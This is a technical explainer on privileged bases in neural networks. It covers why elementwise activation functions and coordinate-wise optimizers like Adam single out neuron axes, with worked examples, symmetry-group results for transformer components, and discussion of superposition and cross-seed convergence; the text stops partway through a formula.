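# Privileged bases in neural networks: why individual neurons may be meaningful units, and what comparing neurons across training runs tests

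## Neurons, axes and rotations: the four claims to be tested

An artificial neural network transforms its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activation vector, and each number belongs to one unit, or neuron. If a layer has $n$ neurons, each input to the network produces an activation vector that is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks, needs a way to describe where these points fall and why. The obvious way is to ask what makes each neuron respond. The same points can also be described just as exactly along other axes, each a mixture of many neurons. The question of privileged bases is whether the neuron-by-neuron description has any advantage over the others, and if so, what that advantage is.

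### A layer and its axes

The neuron basis, also called the native basis, is the set of coordinate axes with one axis per neuron. In a layer of two neurons the axes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose one picture produces the activations (3, 4) and another produces (1, 2). A rotation multiplies every activation vector by an orthogonal matrix, meaning a matrix $R$ with $R^{\top}R = I$. Take

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

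The rotation moves the first picture to (5, 0) and the second to (2.2, 0.4). All four coordinates change, but the geometry stays the same: the first vector still has length 5, the two points are still $\sqrt{8}$ apart, and their dot product is still 11. An observer would, however, interpret the individual coordinates differently. The second coordinate responds strongly to the first picture in the neuron basis, but is zero for that picture after the rotation.

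A purely linear network gives no reason to treat individual neurons as more meaningful than other directions in activation space. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $O W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 O^{-1}$, where $O$ is an orthogonal matrix, changes what every middle neuron responds to but leaves the function the same, because $W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$. A single neuron in such a network could therefore represent any feature.

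Most networks put an activation function between their linear steps, usually an elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately. The standard example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying ReLU to (4, −3) gives (4, 0), which $R$ then turns into (2.4, −3.2). Rotating first turns (4, −3) into (0, −5), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). Because the order matters, a later layer can no longer simply undo the rotation, and the same is true of rotations in general.

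### Two kinds of vector in a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, contains vectors of both sorts. Its backbone is the residual stream, a running vector for each token of text. Every layer reads from this vector through a linear map and adds its result back through another. The MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") do this in three steps. With $x$ for the residual stream, an MLP layer computes

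$$a = \sigma(W_I\,x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + W_O\,a,$$

where $\sigma$ is an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU or its smoother relative GeLU. The vector $a$ holds the MLP neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. The attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, also read and write linearly.

We can therefore rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, by replacing $x$ with $Rx$, every reading matrix $W_I$ with $W_I R^{\top}$ and every writing matrix $W_O$ with $R W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw this conclusion after setting aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most transformers apply whenever a layer reads the stream. We cannot rotate $a$ in the same way, because $\sigma$ has already acted on each of its coordinates.

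### What "privileged basis" means

The term entered the interpretability literature through that 2021 paper. Elhage and colleagues say a basis is privileged when some aspect of a model's architecture encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. By their account, a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations have a privileged basis, but its residual stream and an attention layer's keys, queries and values do not.

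*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes representations that have a privileged basis from those that don't. If only linear operations surround a representation, one can multiply by any invertible matrix $M$ before it and by $M^{-1}$ after it without changing the output, so there is no built-in reason to examine some directions rather than others. A coordinate-wise activation function "breaks the symmetry" by singling out the axes on which it acts. The paper reserves the word "neuron" for the dimensions of a privileged basis. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) also applies the word to the coordinates of the residual stream, which is more convenient when the question is whether those coordinates are privileged.

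The 2021 definition joins a cause (something in the architecture) to an expected effect (features that align with neurons). Its originators separated the two in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), writing that a privileged basis creates an incentive for alignment but does not guarantee it, and that it is only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Later usage was looser, and Brown and colleagues remark that interpretability researchers often assume a privileged basis wherever a layer has an elementwise operation. The term is clearer if it names only the cause. A privileged basis is then a set of axes that something in the architecture or training process treats differently from rotated axes. The definition includes the training process because an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also work coordinate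 by coordinate, as the popular Adam optimizer does.

### Superposition, and why a neuron can be hard to read

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents separately from others, such as a curve at a certain angle or a plural noun. Features are commonly assumed to correspond to directions in activation space. Under that assumption, *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a representation basis-aligned if each feature's direction is exactly one neuron axis, and partially basis-aligned if each direction involves only a few neurons.

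There may be too many features for each to have its own neuron. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair then has a dot product of −0.5, so activating one feature disturbs the readings of the other two. This matters little if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present and two seldom occur together. Interference is also much easier to keep small in high-dimensional spaces, because $n$ dimensions hold only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe two opposing pressures on a layer with an activation function, with the privileged basis encouraging features to align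 with neurons and superposition discouraging it.

Superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features, and it would explain polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars. Superposition implies polysemanticity, but the reverse does not hold. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* quotes Neel Nanda's glossary, which points out that a layer might have a perfectly interpretable basis that is not the standard one. For example, two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would make both neurons of a two-neuron layer polysemantic without superposition, and the matrix $R$ above would separate the features.

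### Four claims

Someone who says that neurons are "meaningful units" may be asserting any of the following.

1. Special treatment: the architecture or the optimizer acts on the neuron axes in a way that it does not act on rotated axes.
2. Alignment: the activations of the trained network line up with those axes, so that the statistics of single coordinates change when one rotates the layer.
3. Convergence: the same axes recur in networks trained from different seeds.
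4. Content: the axes carry features that a person can recognise.

A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and usually the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds are the closest this field has to a repeated experiment. The convergence claim needs the qualification "up to reordering" because shuffling a layer's neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Neuron 17 in one network may therefore correspond to neuron 803 in another.

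The four claims need different evidence. Special treatment can mostly be checked by reading the equations of the model and the optimizer. Testing alignment requires one trained network and a sample of its activations. Testing convergence requires at least two networks, but no knowledge of what any neuron means. Testing content requires something outside the network to compare with, such as labels or human judgement, and a definition of "feature" that does not assume the answer. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues favour defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular, and it is poorly suited to this test because it already assumes that features belong in neurons.

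Parts of this division are already in the literature. Brown and colleagues treat whether a basis is privileged and whether it is convergent as separate questions. De Varda and colleagues distinguish convergence from content and call them independent. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes convergence more precise by separating weak alignment, in which a linear map carries one network's representation onto another's, from strong alignment, in which the individual axes agree. Only strong alignment counts as convergence in the third claim.

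A small constructed example shows that some of the claims can hold when others fail. Suppose a network must copy two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, through a hidden layer of four ReLU neurons. This is possible because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z. In network A, the neurons receive $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$, and the output layer subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's and the fourth's from the third's. Network B first forms the mixtures $u = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and $v = -0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$. Its neurons receive $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, and its output layer recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ from their activations. On the input (3, 4), the hidden activations are (3, 0, 4, 0) in A and (5, 0, 0, 0) in B. Both networks output (3, 4), and their outputs also match on every other input.

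Special treatment holds in both networks, since ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Alignment also holds in both, because at most two of the four neurons are active on any input, a pattern that a random rotation of the layer would destroy. Convergence fails, because no reordering turns A's neurons into B's. If $x_1$ is a temperature and $x_2$ a humidity, a person could name every neuron in A but none in B. The nonlinearity rules out rotating the hidden layer once it is in place, but it doesn't determine which mixtures of the inputs the network sends to that layer. Only experiments can show which mixtures training selects on tasks that favor some mixtures more than copying does.

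The residual stream could show the reverse pattern, alignment with the axes even though the architecture doesn't treat them specially. According to *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), if no basis is privileged, a large feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should spread over all $d$ coordinates and contribute roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its magnitude to each, or about 1/32 in a stream of 1,024 dimensions. If a few coordinates persistently carried far more than that, something other than the linear reads and writes must have broken the symmetry between directions.

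### What depends on the answer

Much interpretability work studies single neurons. Researchers collect the inputs that excite a neuron most, write a description, then perhaps switch the neuron off to see what the network loses. De Varda and colleagues point out that if the axes are arbitrary, studying neurons this way reveals nothing that studying random directions would not, and only methods that work on directions or subspaces make sense. If the axes are special, the neurons are a ready-made starting point. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the situation to reverse engineering a computer program. Programmers have reason to keep related information together in bytes because the processor's operations act on bytes, and activation functions may similarly lead networks to keep a feature in one neuron. Reverse engineering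 is much easier for an analyst who knows where the variables lie in memory than for one who must first work out how to divide the memory up.

A neuron should be compared with a random direction, not with an ideal unit that has a single meaning. De Varda and colleagues argue that polysemanticity does not settle the matter against neurons, because a neuron that responds to several things could still favour some information more than a random mixture of all the neurons would. Content is therefore a matter of degree, and a layer can have it even if most of its neurons are hard to describe.

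The answer also affects how researchers compare whole networks. Many standard measures ignore rotations by design. One of the best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers on the same inputs, one row per input and one column per neuron, with each column centred on zero. The linear version is

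$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing $X$ with $XU$ for an orthogonal $U$ changes none of the three terms, so a layer and its rotated copy score a perfect 1. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares the distances between stimuli, has the same blindness, and *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) notes that it rates rotated representations as highly similar to the originals.

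Kornblith and colleagues regard this invariance to rotation as a virtue. A similarity measure should not change when neurons are reordered, and one that is invariant to all rotations meets this requirement automatically. They add that when a network's initial weights have no preferred direction, gradient descent on rotated activations yields the same distribution of training runs as gradient descent on the originals. This argument holds for the layer that receives the activations, but it does not cover the nonlinearity that produced them, so it cannot show that the producing layer might equally well have used other axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, raise a similar concern about neuroscience, where such methods analyse the geometry of a population of neurons and disregard what each neuron responds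 to. Even a CKA of 1 cannot establish the convergence claim, because two networks can reach that score without having a single neuron in common.

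## Working out which changes of axes the architecture permits

We can test whether an architecture treats a layer's axes as special by changing the axes and checking whether adjusting the neighbouring weights can restore the original function. If it always can, the architecture gives no reason to prefer the old axes to the new ones.

### Linear layers and ReLU layers

In a two-layer linear network, the second layer can always undo a change of the hidden layer's axes, because $W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$ for any rotation or other invertible matrix $R$. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such freedoms and shows that bias terms don't interfere, as long as the first layer's bias changes along with its weights. The possible choices of $R$ give a hidden layer of $n$ neurons an $n^2$-dimensional family of equivalent versions, and rotations account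 for $n(n-1)/2$ of those dimensions. Rotations are harder to rule out than the rest because they don't change the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on that sum, favours some ways of stretching the axes over others, but it doesn't favour one rotation over another.

Now put a ReLU between the two layers and rotate its input by 45 degrees:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(0,-1).$$

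Without the rotation, the layer outputs ReLU(x) = (0, 0). With it, $Rx$ = (0.707, −0.707), so the layer outputs ReLU(Rx) = (0.707, 0). Every linear map sends zero to zero, so none can turn the old activations into the new ones. No linear map can turn the new activations into the old ones either. For the input (−0.707, 0.707), the original layer outputs (0, 0.707), while the rotated layer receives (−1, 0) and outputs (0, 0), from which the next layer cannot recover the 0.707. Adding a bias to the next layer doesn't help, because doubling the input changes the original output to (0, 1.414) while the rotated layer still outputs (0, 0).

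A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately prevents the axes from being rotated freely, but some nonlinear functions act on the whole vector. Zhao and Walters' survey includes radial activations, $\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z\rVert)\,z$, which scale a vector by an amount that depends on its length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before such a function gives the same result as rotating after it, and the axes can still be rotated freely, as in a linear network. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) builds on functions of this type and treats the individual neuron as an artefact of the symmetry that the designer chose, not as an intrinsic property of the activation space.

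### The intertwiner group

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, turned this test into a general calculation. For an activation function $\sigma$ applied to $n$ neurons, they define the intertwiner group as the set of invertible matrices $A$ for which some invertible $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

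$A$ is a change of axes before the activation function, and $B$ is the resulting change after it, which the next layer must cancel. The group of permitted changes $A$ has a short description for each common activation function.

| Activation function | Permitted $A$ | Resulting $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (a linear layer) | any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| Sigmoid, GeLU | permutations | $A$ |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | $A$ |
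| Polynomial $x^d$, $d \ge 2$ | permutations with nonzero rescaling | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |

The proof starts by differentiating coordinate $i$ of the defining equation with respect to $x_j$:

$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ has two nonzero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$. Hold $x_j$ at a value where $\sigma'(x_j)$ is not zero and vary $x_k$. The right-hand side stays fixed, while the argument of $\sigma'$ on the left takes every real value. So $\sigma'$ must be the same everywhere, which makes $\sigma$ a straight line. For any other activation function (Godfrey and colleagues assume it has a derivative at all but finitely many points), each row of $A$ has exactly one nonzero entry. Because $A$ is invertible, these entries are in different columns, so $A$ is a permutation combined with a rescaling.

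The remaining question is for which $\lambda$ a single neuron's $\sigma(\lambda x)$ is a fixed multiple of $\sigma(x)$. For ReLU, every positive $\lambda$ works. No negative $\lambda$ works, because ReLU(−x) is positive when $x$ is negative, while ReLU(x) is zero. For GeLU, defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$ where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, only $\lambda = 1$ works.

Godfrey and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 shows that ReLU's group contains exactly those invertible matrices that map the set of positive half-axes onto itself. It also shows that the group determines the neuron axes, because if every matrix in the group maps some finite set of rays onto itself, all of those rays lie along neuron axes, in either direction. The ray through (1, 1), for example, can't belong to such a set. Rescaling the first neuron by $t$ moves it to the ray through $(t, 1)$, which is different for every $t$,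 so no finite set could contain them all. The same happens to any ray with at least two nonzero coordinates.

The converse depends on rescaling, which GeLU does not permit. GeLU's group contains only permutations, which leave the ray through (1, 1) in place, so the group alone does not identify the axes. The function itself does identify them, because the same differentiation argument shows that the neuron axes are the only ones, up to reordering and rescaling, along which GeLU splits into separate functions of one coordinate each. This version of the result is the relevant one for the many language models that use GeLU.

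The group also shows which differences a comparison of two networks should ignore. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes an argument for ignoring all invertible linear changes, because the next linear layer could reverse them. Like Kornblith and colleagues' argument about rotations, this holds for the layer that takes the activations as input but not for the nonlinearity that produced them. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) follows the group more closely, standardising each coordinate before comparing networks so that differences in the scale of individual neurons don't affect the result.

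### Applying the test to a transformer

The same reasoning covers each kind of vector in a transformer.

| Vector | Changes of axes that leave the function unchanged |
|---|---|
| MLP neurons with ReLU | reordering, positive rescaling |
| MLP neurons with GeLU | reordering |
| Gated MLP neurons | reordering, nonzero rescaling |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | any invertible matrix |
| Queries and keys with rotary position embedding | rotation and rescaling within each pair of coordinates |
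| Values of an attention head | any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream | one rotation, shared by all layers |

**Gated MLP layers.** Many recent language models replace the plain MLP with a gated one, such as SwiGLU, which computes

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x)\odot(W_u x),$$

where SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives the rescaling freedom: multiply row $j$ of $W_u$ by some $c_j$, divide the matching column of the output matrix by $c_j$, and leave the gate alone. One might expect more freedom than this, because the $W_u$ branch is linear. But the gate multiplies each coordinate by its own factor, and the factors change from input to input. A matrix that mixed coordinates before the gate would need one fixed counterpart after it that worked for every combination of factors,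 and only a matrix that does no mixing has one. The multiplication would fix the axes here even if SwiGLU had no other nonlinearity.

The scale and sign of a gated neuron are arbitrary, because one can double all of its activations or flip their signs without changing what the model computes. A ranking of such neurons by raw activation size therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

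Engineers meet the same limits when they modify trained models. *GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make a model easier to store in low-precision numbers. It can absorb a rotation of the value vectors into the weights, but it can't fully absorb a rotation of the MLP's hidden vector. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, prove that the activation function determines when a fine-tuning method can fold its learned scale factors into the preceding weights. This works for a positive factor c with ReLU, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), but not with GeLU.

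**Attention heads.** An attention head computes a query $q = W_Q x$ for one token and a key $k = W_K x'$ for another, and their dot product determines how much the first token attends to the second. Replacing $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$ preserves every dot product, for any invertible $M$. The softmax is nonlinear, but it acts on the dot products and not on the individual coordinates of $q$ and $k$, so it doesn't restrict $M$. The head then averages the values $W_V x$ over tokens, using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Replacing $W_V$ with $NW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O N^{-1}$ therefore leaves the output unchanged, for any invertible $N$. Query heads that share one set of values must also share $N$.

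Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that a standard attention layer has no other freedoms of this kind except reordering its heads, under conditions that include full-rank projection matrices. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a 110-million-parameter transformer, which matches 144 heads with two free 64-by-64 matrices each. In GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors.

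Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, removes most of the freedom to change the axes of the queries and keys. It encodes a token's position by rotating successive pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the position. A change of axes must commute with all of these rotations, which leaves only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For a head with 64 query coordinates, this reduces the space of allowed rotations from 2,016 dimensions to 32. RoPE singles out a set of planes but no direction within them, so the queries and keys have something between a privileged basis and none.

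Kim shows what can go wrong when researchers overlook these freedoms. Many methods for removing unneeded attention heads rank them by the size of their gradients. Kim multiplied the queries of each head by a constant and divided the keys by the same constant, which left every prediction unchanged but altered the gradients. In the largest of 14 tests of model-wide pruning, on a sentiment classifier, the ranking selected 22 heads to remove from each of the two equivalent versions, and the lists differed in four places. After pruning, one version classified 50.92% of validation examples correctly and the other 94.84%.

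**The residual stream.** The matrices that read from and write to the residual stream can compensate for a rotation of its axes, but normalisation rules out most other changes. Rotations preserve a vector's root-mean-square size, so dividing by that size gives the same result before or after a rotation. This is not true of invertible matrices in general. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the residual stream, tested this on a model that uses root-mean-square normalisation with a single learned scale. They applied the same random rotation to every reading and writing matrix. The test loss, about 3.02 nats for the baseline model, changed far less than it does between training seeds. Standard LayerNorm adds a small dependence on the axes.

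### What residual connections change

In a plain stack of layers, each hidden layer has its own group of permitted changes of axes. A residual connection makes these choices depend on each other. The vector after a block is $x + F(x)$, where $F$ is the block's computation. If the axes rotate by $R$ before the block and by $R'$ after it, the output should contain $R'x$, but the connection that bypasses the block delivers $Rx$. The rotations must therefore be equal unless $F$ can supply the difference $(R'-R)x$, as a linear block could.

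Godfrey and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for ReLU networks with residual connections, where all the layers that those connections link must use the same permutation and rescaling. Coordinate 17 of the stream is therefore the same coordinate at every depth, so it is reasonable to follow it through a network. Whether the stream's coordinates are privileged still depends on whether an elementwise function acts on the stream itself. In a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a ReLU follows each addition, so the stream has a privileged basis. The newer image model ConvNeXt and typical transformers have no activation function at that point.

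*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports evidence of these constraints in trained weights. In residual networks with ReLU, GeLU or SiLU, a score for how well the weights of adjacent layers line up reached about 0.96, compared with 0.257 without an activation function. The paper attributes the difference to the elementwise functions, which don't permit one layer's axes to rotate relative to the next, as linear layers do. But the score only compares layers with each other, so a high value does not mean that either layer's features lie along the neuron axes.

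### From special axes to meaningful neurons

The intertwiner calculation does not depend on training, so it holds even for a network with random weights, which has learned no features. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with the same variance, as they often are, then $RW_1$ has the same distribution as $W_1$, and the inputs to the neurons start out with no preferred axes. Anything recognisable that later appears on the neuron axes must come from training.

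The calculation shows that, within a fixed set of weights, one cannot rotate a ReLU or GeLU layer and undo the effect in the next layer. It does not establish the stronger claim that two networks computing the same function must have the same neurons, though this is nearly true for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Each neuron puts a crease in the network's output along the line or plane where it switches on, and any other network with the same output needs creases in the same places. Zhao and Walters' survey cites a 2020 proof that the only changes to such a network's weights that preserve its output are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, except where two neurons switch at the same place.

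In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) work out what happens in the exceptional cases. They group neurons by where they switch and call a group essential if its crease remains in the output. Under the changes they study, every equivalent network keeps at least one neuron from each essential group, though it may rescale or duplicate neurons and add others whose effects cancel. The copying networks A and B from the earlier example are an extreme case. Each neuron's crease cancels its partner's, so the output has no creases, no group is essential, and the function places no constraint on the neurons. Most useful functions would constrain them more. Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden freedoms, and the survey reports experiments in which these became more likely as depth increased and less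 likely as width increased.

Two training runs, however, have only the task in common, and a task rarely determines the function on every possible input. Take XOR, where the network must output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both of these networks solve it:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

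On binary inputs, the neurons of $f$ detect "only the first" and "only the second", while those of $g$ count the ones and detect "both". The networks give the same outputs on the task's four inputs but differ elsewhere. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives 1. A person could name every neuron in both networks, but reordering the neurons of one can't produce the other. Theiss and colleagues found similar variety when they trained two-neuron networks on XOR. From random starting points, gradient descent reached six distinct solutions, which fell into two families that compute different functions. They also measured how similar each network's hidden activations were for each pair of inputs, and these similarities were nearly uncorrelated between the families. So even a very small network with a privileged basis can have more than one good set of features.

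### Why training might use the special axes

We can infer that individual neurons are meaningful from the architecture's special treatment of their axes only if we also assume that training benefits from placing features on those axes. The best reason to believe this is that elementwise functions can damage features that lie along other directions.

Suppose a layer must carry two features whose strengths are never negative. On the neuron axes, the activations are the two strengths, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Rotating the code by the 45-degree matrix above turns the first feature alone, at strength 1, into (0.707, 0.707), and the second into (−0.707, 0.707), which ReLU changes to (0, 0.707). A linear readout can still recover either feature when it appears alone. But when both appear at strength 1, the activations are (0, 1.414), and the same readout gives strengths of 0 and 2. The two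 single-feature cases completely determine the readout, so no linear readout can get both of them right and also get the combined case right.

Training could avoid the problem with a bias instead of alignment. If neither strength exceeds 1, adding a bias of 1 to the first neuron keeps both neurons' inputs from going negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the axes can again be rotated freely for the inputs that occur. Zhao and Walters' survey calls freedoms that hold only on particular data data-dependent symmetries. The intertwiner group excludes them because it requires agreement on every possible input. How freely a layer's axes can be changed in practice therefore depends on how often its neurons operate in the curved or clipped part of the activation function.

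Alignment also helps remove noise. Suppose other features disturb each neuron by about 0.1. A neuron with a bias of −0.2 outputs zero for a disturbance of that size but still passes a feature of strength 1 as 0.8. If the same feature were spread evenly over 100 neurons, each would receive only 0.1, and the threshold would erase the feature along with the noise. Elementwise thresholds therefore work best when few neurons are active at a time and each active one carries a large share of one feature, as in a sparse code with little interference.

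Sparsity also weakens the case. In the two-feature example, the rotated code fails only when both features are present, so if they almost never occur together, training puts little pressure on the network to correct it. Superposition also does the least harm when features rarely occur together. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that superposition may arrange features differently in different seeds, in which case reordering and rescaling neurons would not be enough to match two networks.

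A preference for small weights could also supply the missing premise. Theiss and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights removes the extra neurons that cancel each other and weights each remaining feature by its contribution to the output. This makes the geometry of the activations unique for each of their six XOR solutions. But the rule only selects among networks that compute the same function, so it cannot determine which of the two XOR families a training run ends up in.

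Only trained networks can provide direct evidence on the premise. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) argues that elementwise functions provide an "absolute frame" around which representations can organise, and cites earlier experiments that found a tendency to align with it. It also points out that those experiments did not compare elementwise functions with ones that treat all directions alike, so they could not establish whether the activation function or something else in training caused activations to cluster into discrete groups.

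## Checking whether the optimizer prefers certain axes

Like elementwise activation functions, many optimizers act on each coordinate separately. This matters most where the architecture favors no particular axes, as in the residual stream or an attention head's queries and keys, because any privileged basis there must come from training. We can test an optimizer much as we tested the architecture, by rotating the axes and checking whether training still follows the same path.

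### How gradient descent and Adam respond to a rotation

A network with weight vector $w$ has loss $f(w)$. Rotating the axes by an orthogonal matrix $R$ moves each point $w$ to $Rw$ and replaces the loss with $f_R(w) = f(R^{\top}w)$, so each point keeps its loss when it moves. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if its path rotates the same way, so that if it visits $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ on the original loss, it visits $Rw_0, Rw_1, Rw_2, \dots$ on the rotated one.

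Gradient descent passes this test. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_R$ at $Rw$ is $R\nabla f(w)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ leads to

$$Rw - \eta R\nabla f(w) = R\big(w - \eta\nabla f(w)\big),$$

which is the rotated version of the point that the original run reaches. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, makes no difference, because rotating each gradient rotates the sum.

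Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient ($m$) and one of its squared gradient ($v$). After a correction for having started at zero, marked by the hats, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},$$

where the division is coordinate by coordinate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant, typically $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Each weight thus gets a step size suited to its own gradients. The trouble comes from the squaring. Take the gradient (3, 4) and the matrix $R$ from the first section, which rotates it to (5, 0). Squaring first gives (9, 16), which $R$ turns into (18.2, 2.4). Rotating first and then squaring gives (25, 0).

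The difference appears in the first step. There, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\hat v$ is its square, so Adam divides each coordinate by its absolute value, leaving only its sign. The table shows the direction of the first step without the minus sign that makes it point downhill.

| | Step computed in the original axes, gradient (3, 4) | Step computed in the rotated axes, gradient (5, 0), then rotated back |
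|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Adam | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

In the rotated axes, Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes. This matches the direction of gradient descent only because the rotated gradient's second coordinate is exactly zero. With a rotated gradient of (5, 0.01), Adam would step almost exactly along (1, 1) in the rotated axes, about 45 degrees away from the gradient.

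Some changes of axes do not change the path Adam takes. Reordering the gradient's coordinates only reorders their squares, and flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its square unchanged, so Adam is equivariant under any combination of reordering and sign flips. It therefore singles out a set of axes but no particular axis within the set. If Adam made some coordinates of a vector unusual, and nothing else distinguished the coordinates, the unusual ones would vary from seed to seed.

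### A general test for optimizers

A rotation of parameter space can mix any weights, even weights from different layers, but only some rotations correspond to a change of a layer's axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) isolates these axis changes in a simple case, where the loss depends on two $n \times k$ matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^{\top}$. We can read this as a two-layer linear network with $k$ hidden neurons, where column $j$ of $V$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$ and column $j$ of $U$ holds its outgoing weights. Replacing $U$ with $UQ$ and $V$ with $VQ$, for an orthogonal $Q$, rotates the hidden axes and leaves the product unchanged.

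Singh calls an optimizer gauge-equivariant if, for every $Q$, changing the starting weights from $(U_0, V_0)$ to $(U_0Q, V_0Q)$ changes the weights after every step $t$ from $(U_t, V_t)$ to $(U_tQ, V_tQ)$. Any internal state that affects the updates, such as momentum, must transform to match. The original and rotated runs then compute the same function throughout training. Since the gradient $G$ of either matrix becomes $GQ$ under the rotation, an update rule $\Phi$ that uses only the current gradient is gauge-equivariant if $\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)Q$.

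Singh's Proposition 3.1 says that if a rule applies one fixed function $\varphi$ to every entry of the gradient, it can pass only if $\varphi$ is linear. Two hidden neurons are enough to see why. Choosing $Q = -I$ shows that $\varphi(-a) = -\varphi(a)$, so $\varphi(0) = 0$. Now rotate a gradient row $(a, 0)$ by an angle $\theta$, which makes its first entry $a\cos\theta$. Equivariance requires

$$\varphi(a\cos\theta) = \varphi(a)\cos\theta.$$

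As $\theta$ varies, $\cos\theta$ takes every value from −1 to 1, so $\varphi$ must be proportional to its input. The sign function is not, and Adam's first step applies almost exactly this function to each entry of the gradient.

Theorem 3.2, which Singh adapts from a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues, describes all the rules without memory that pass. They are those of the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^{\top})\,G,$$

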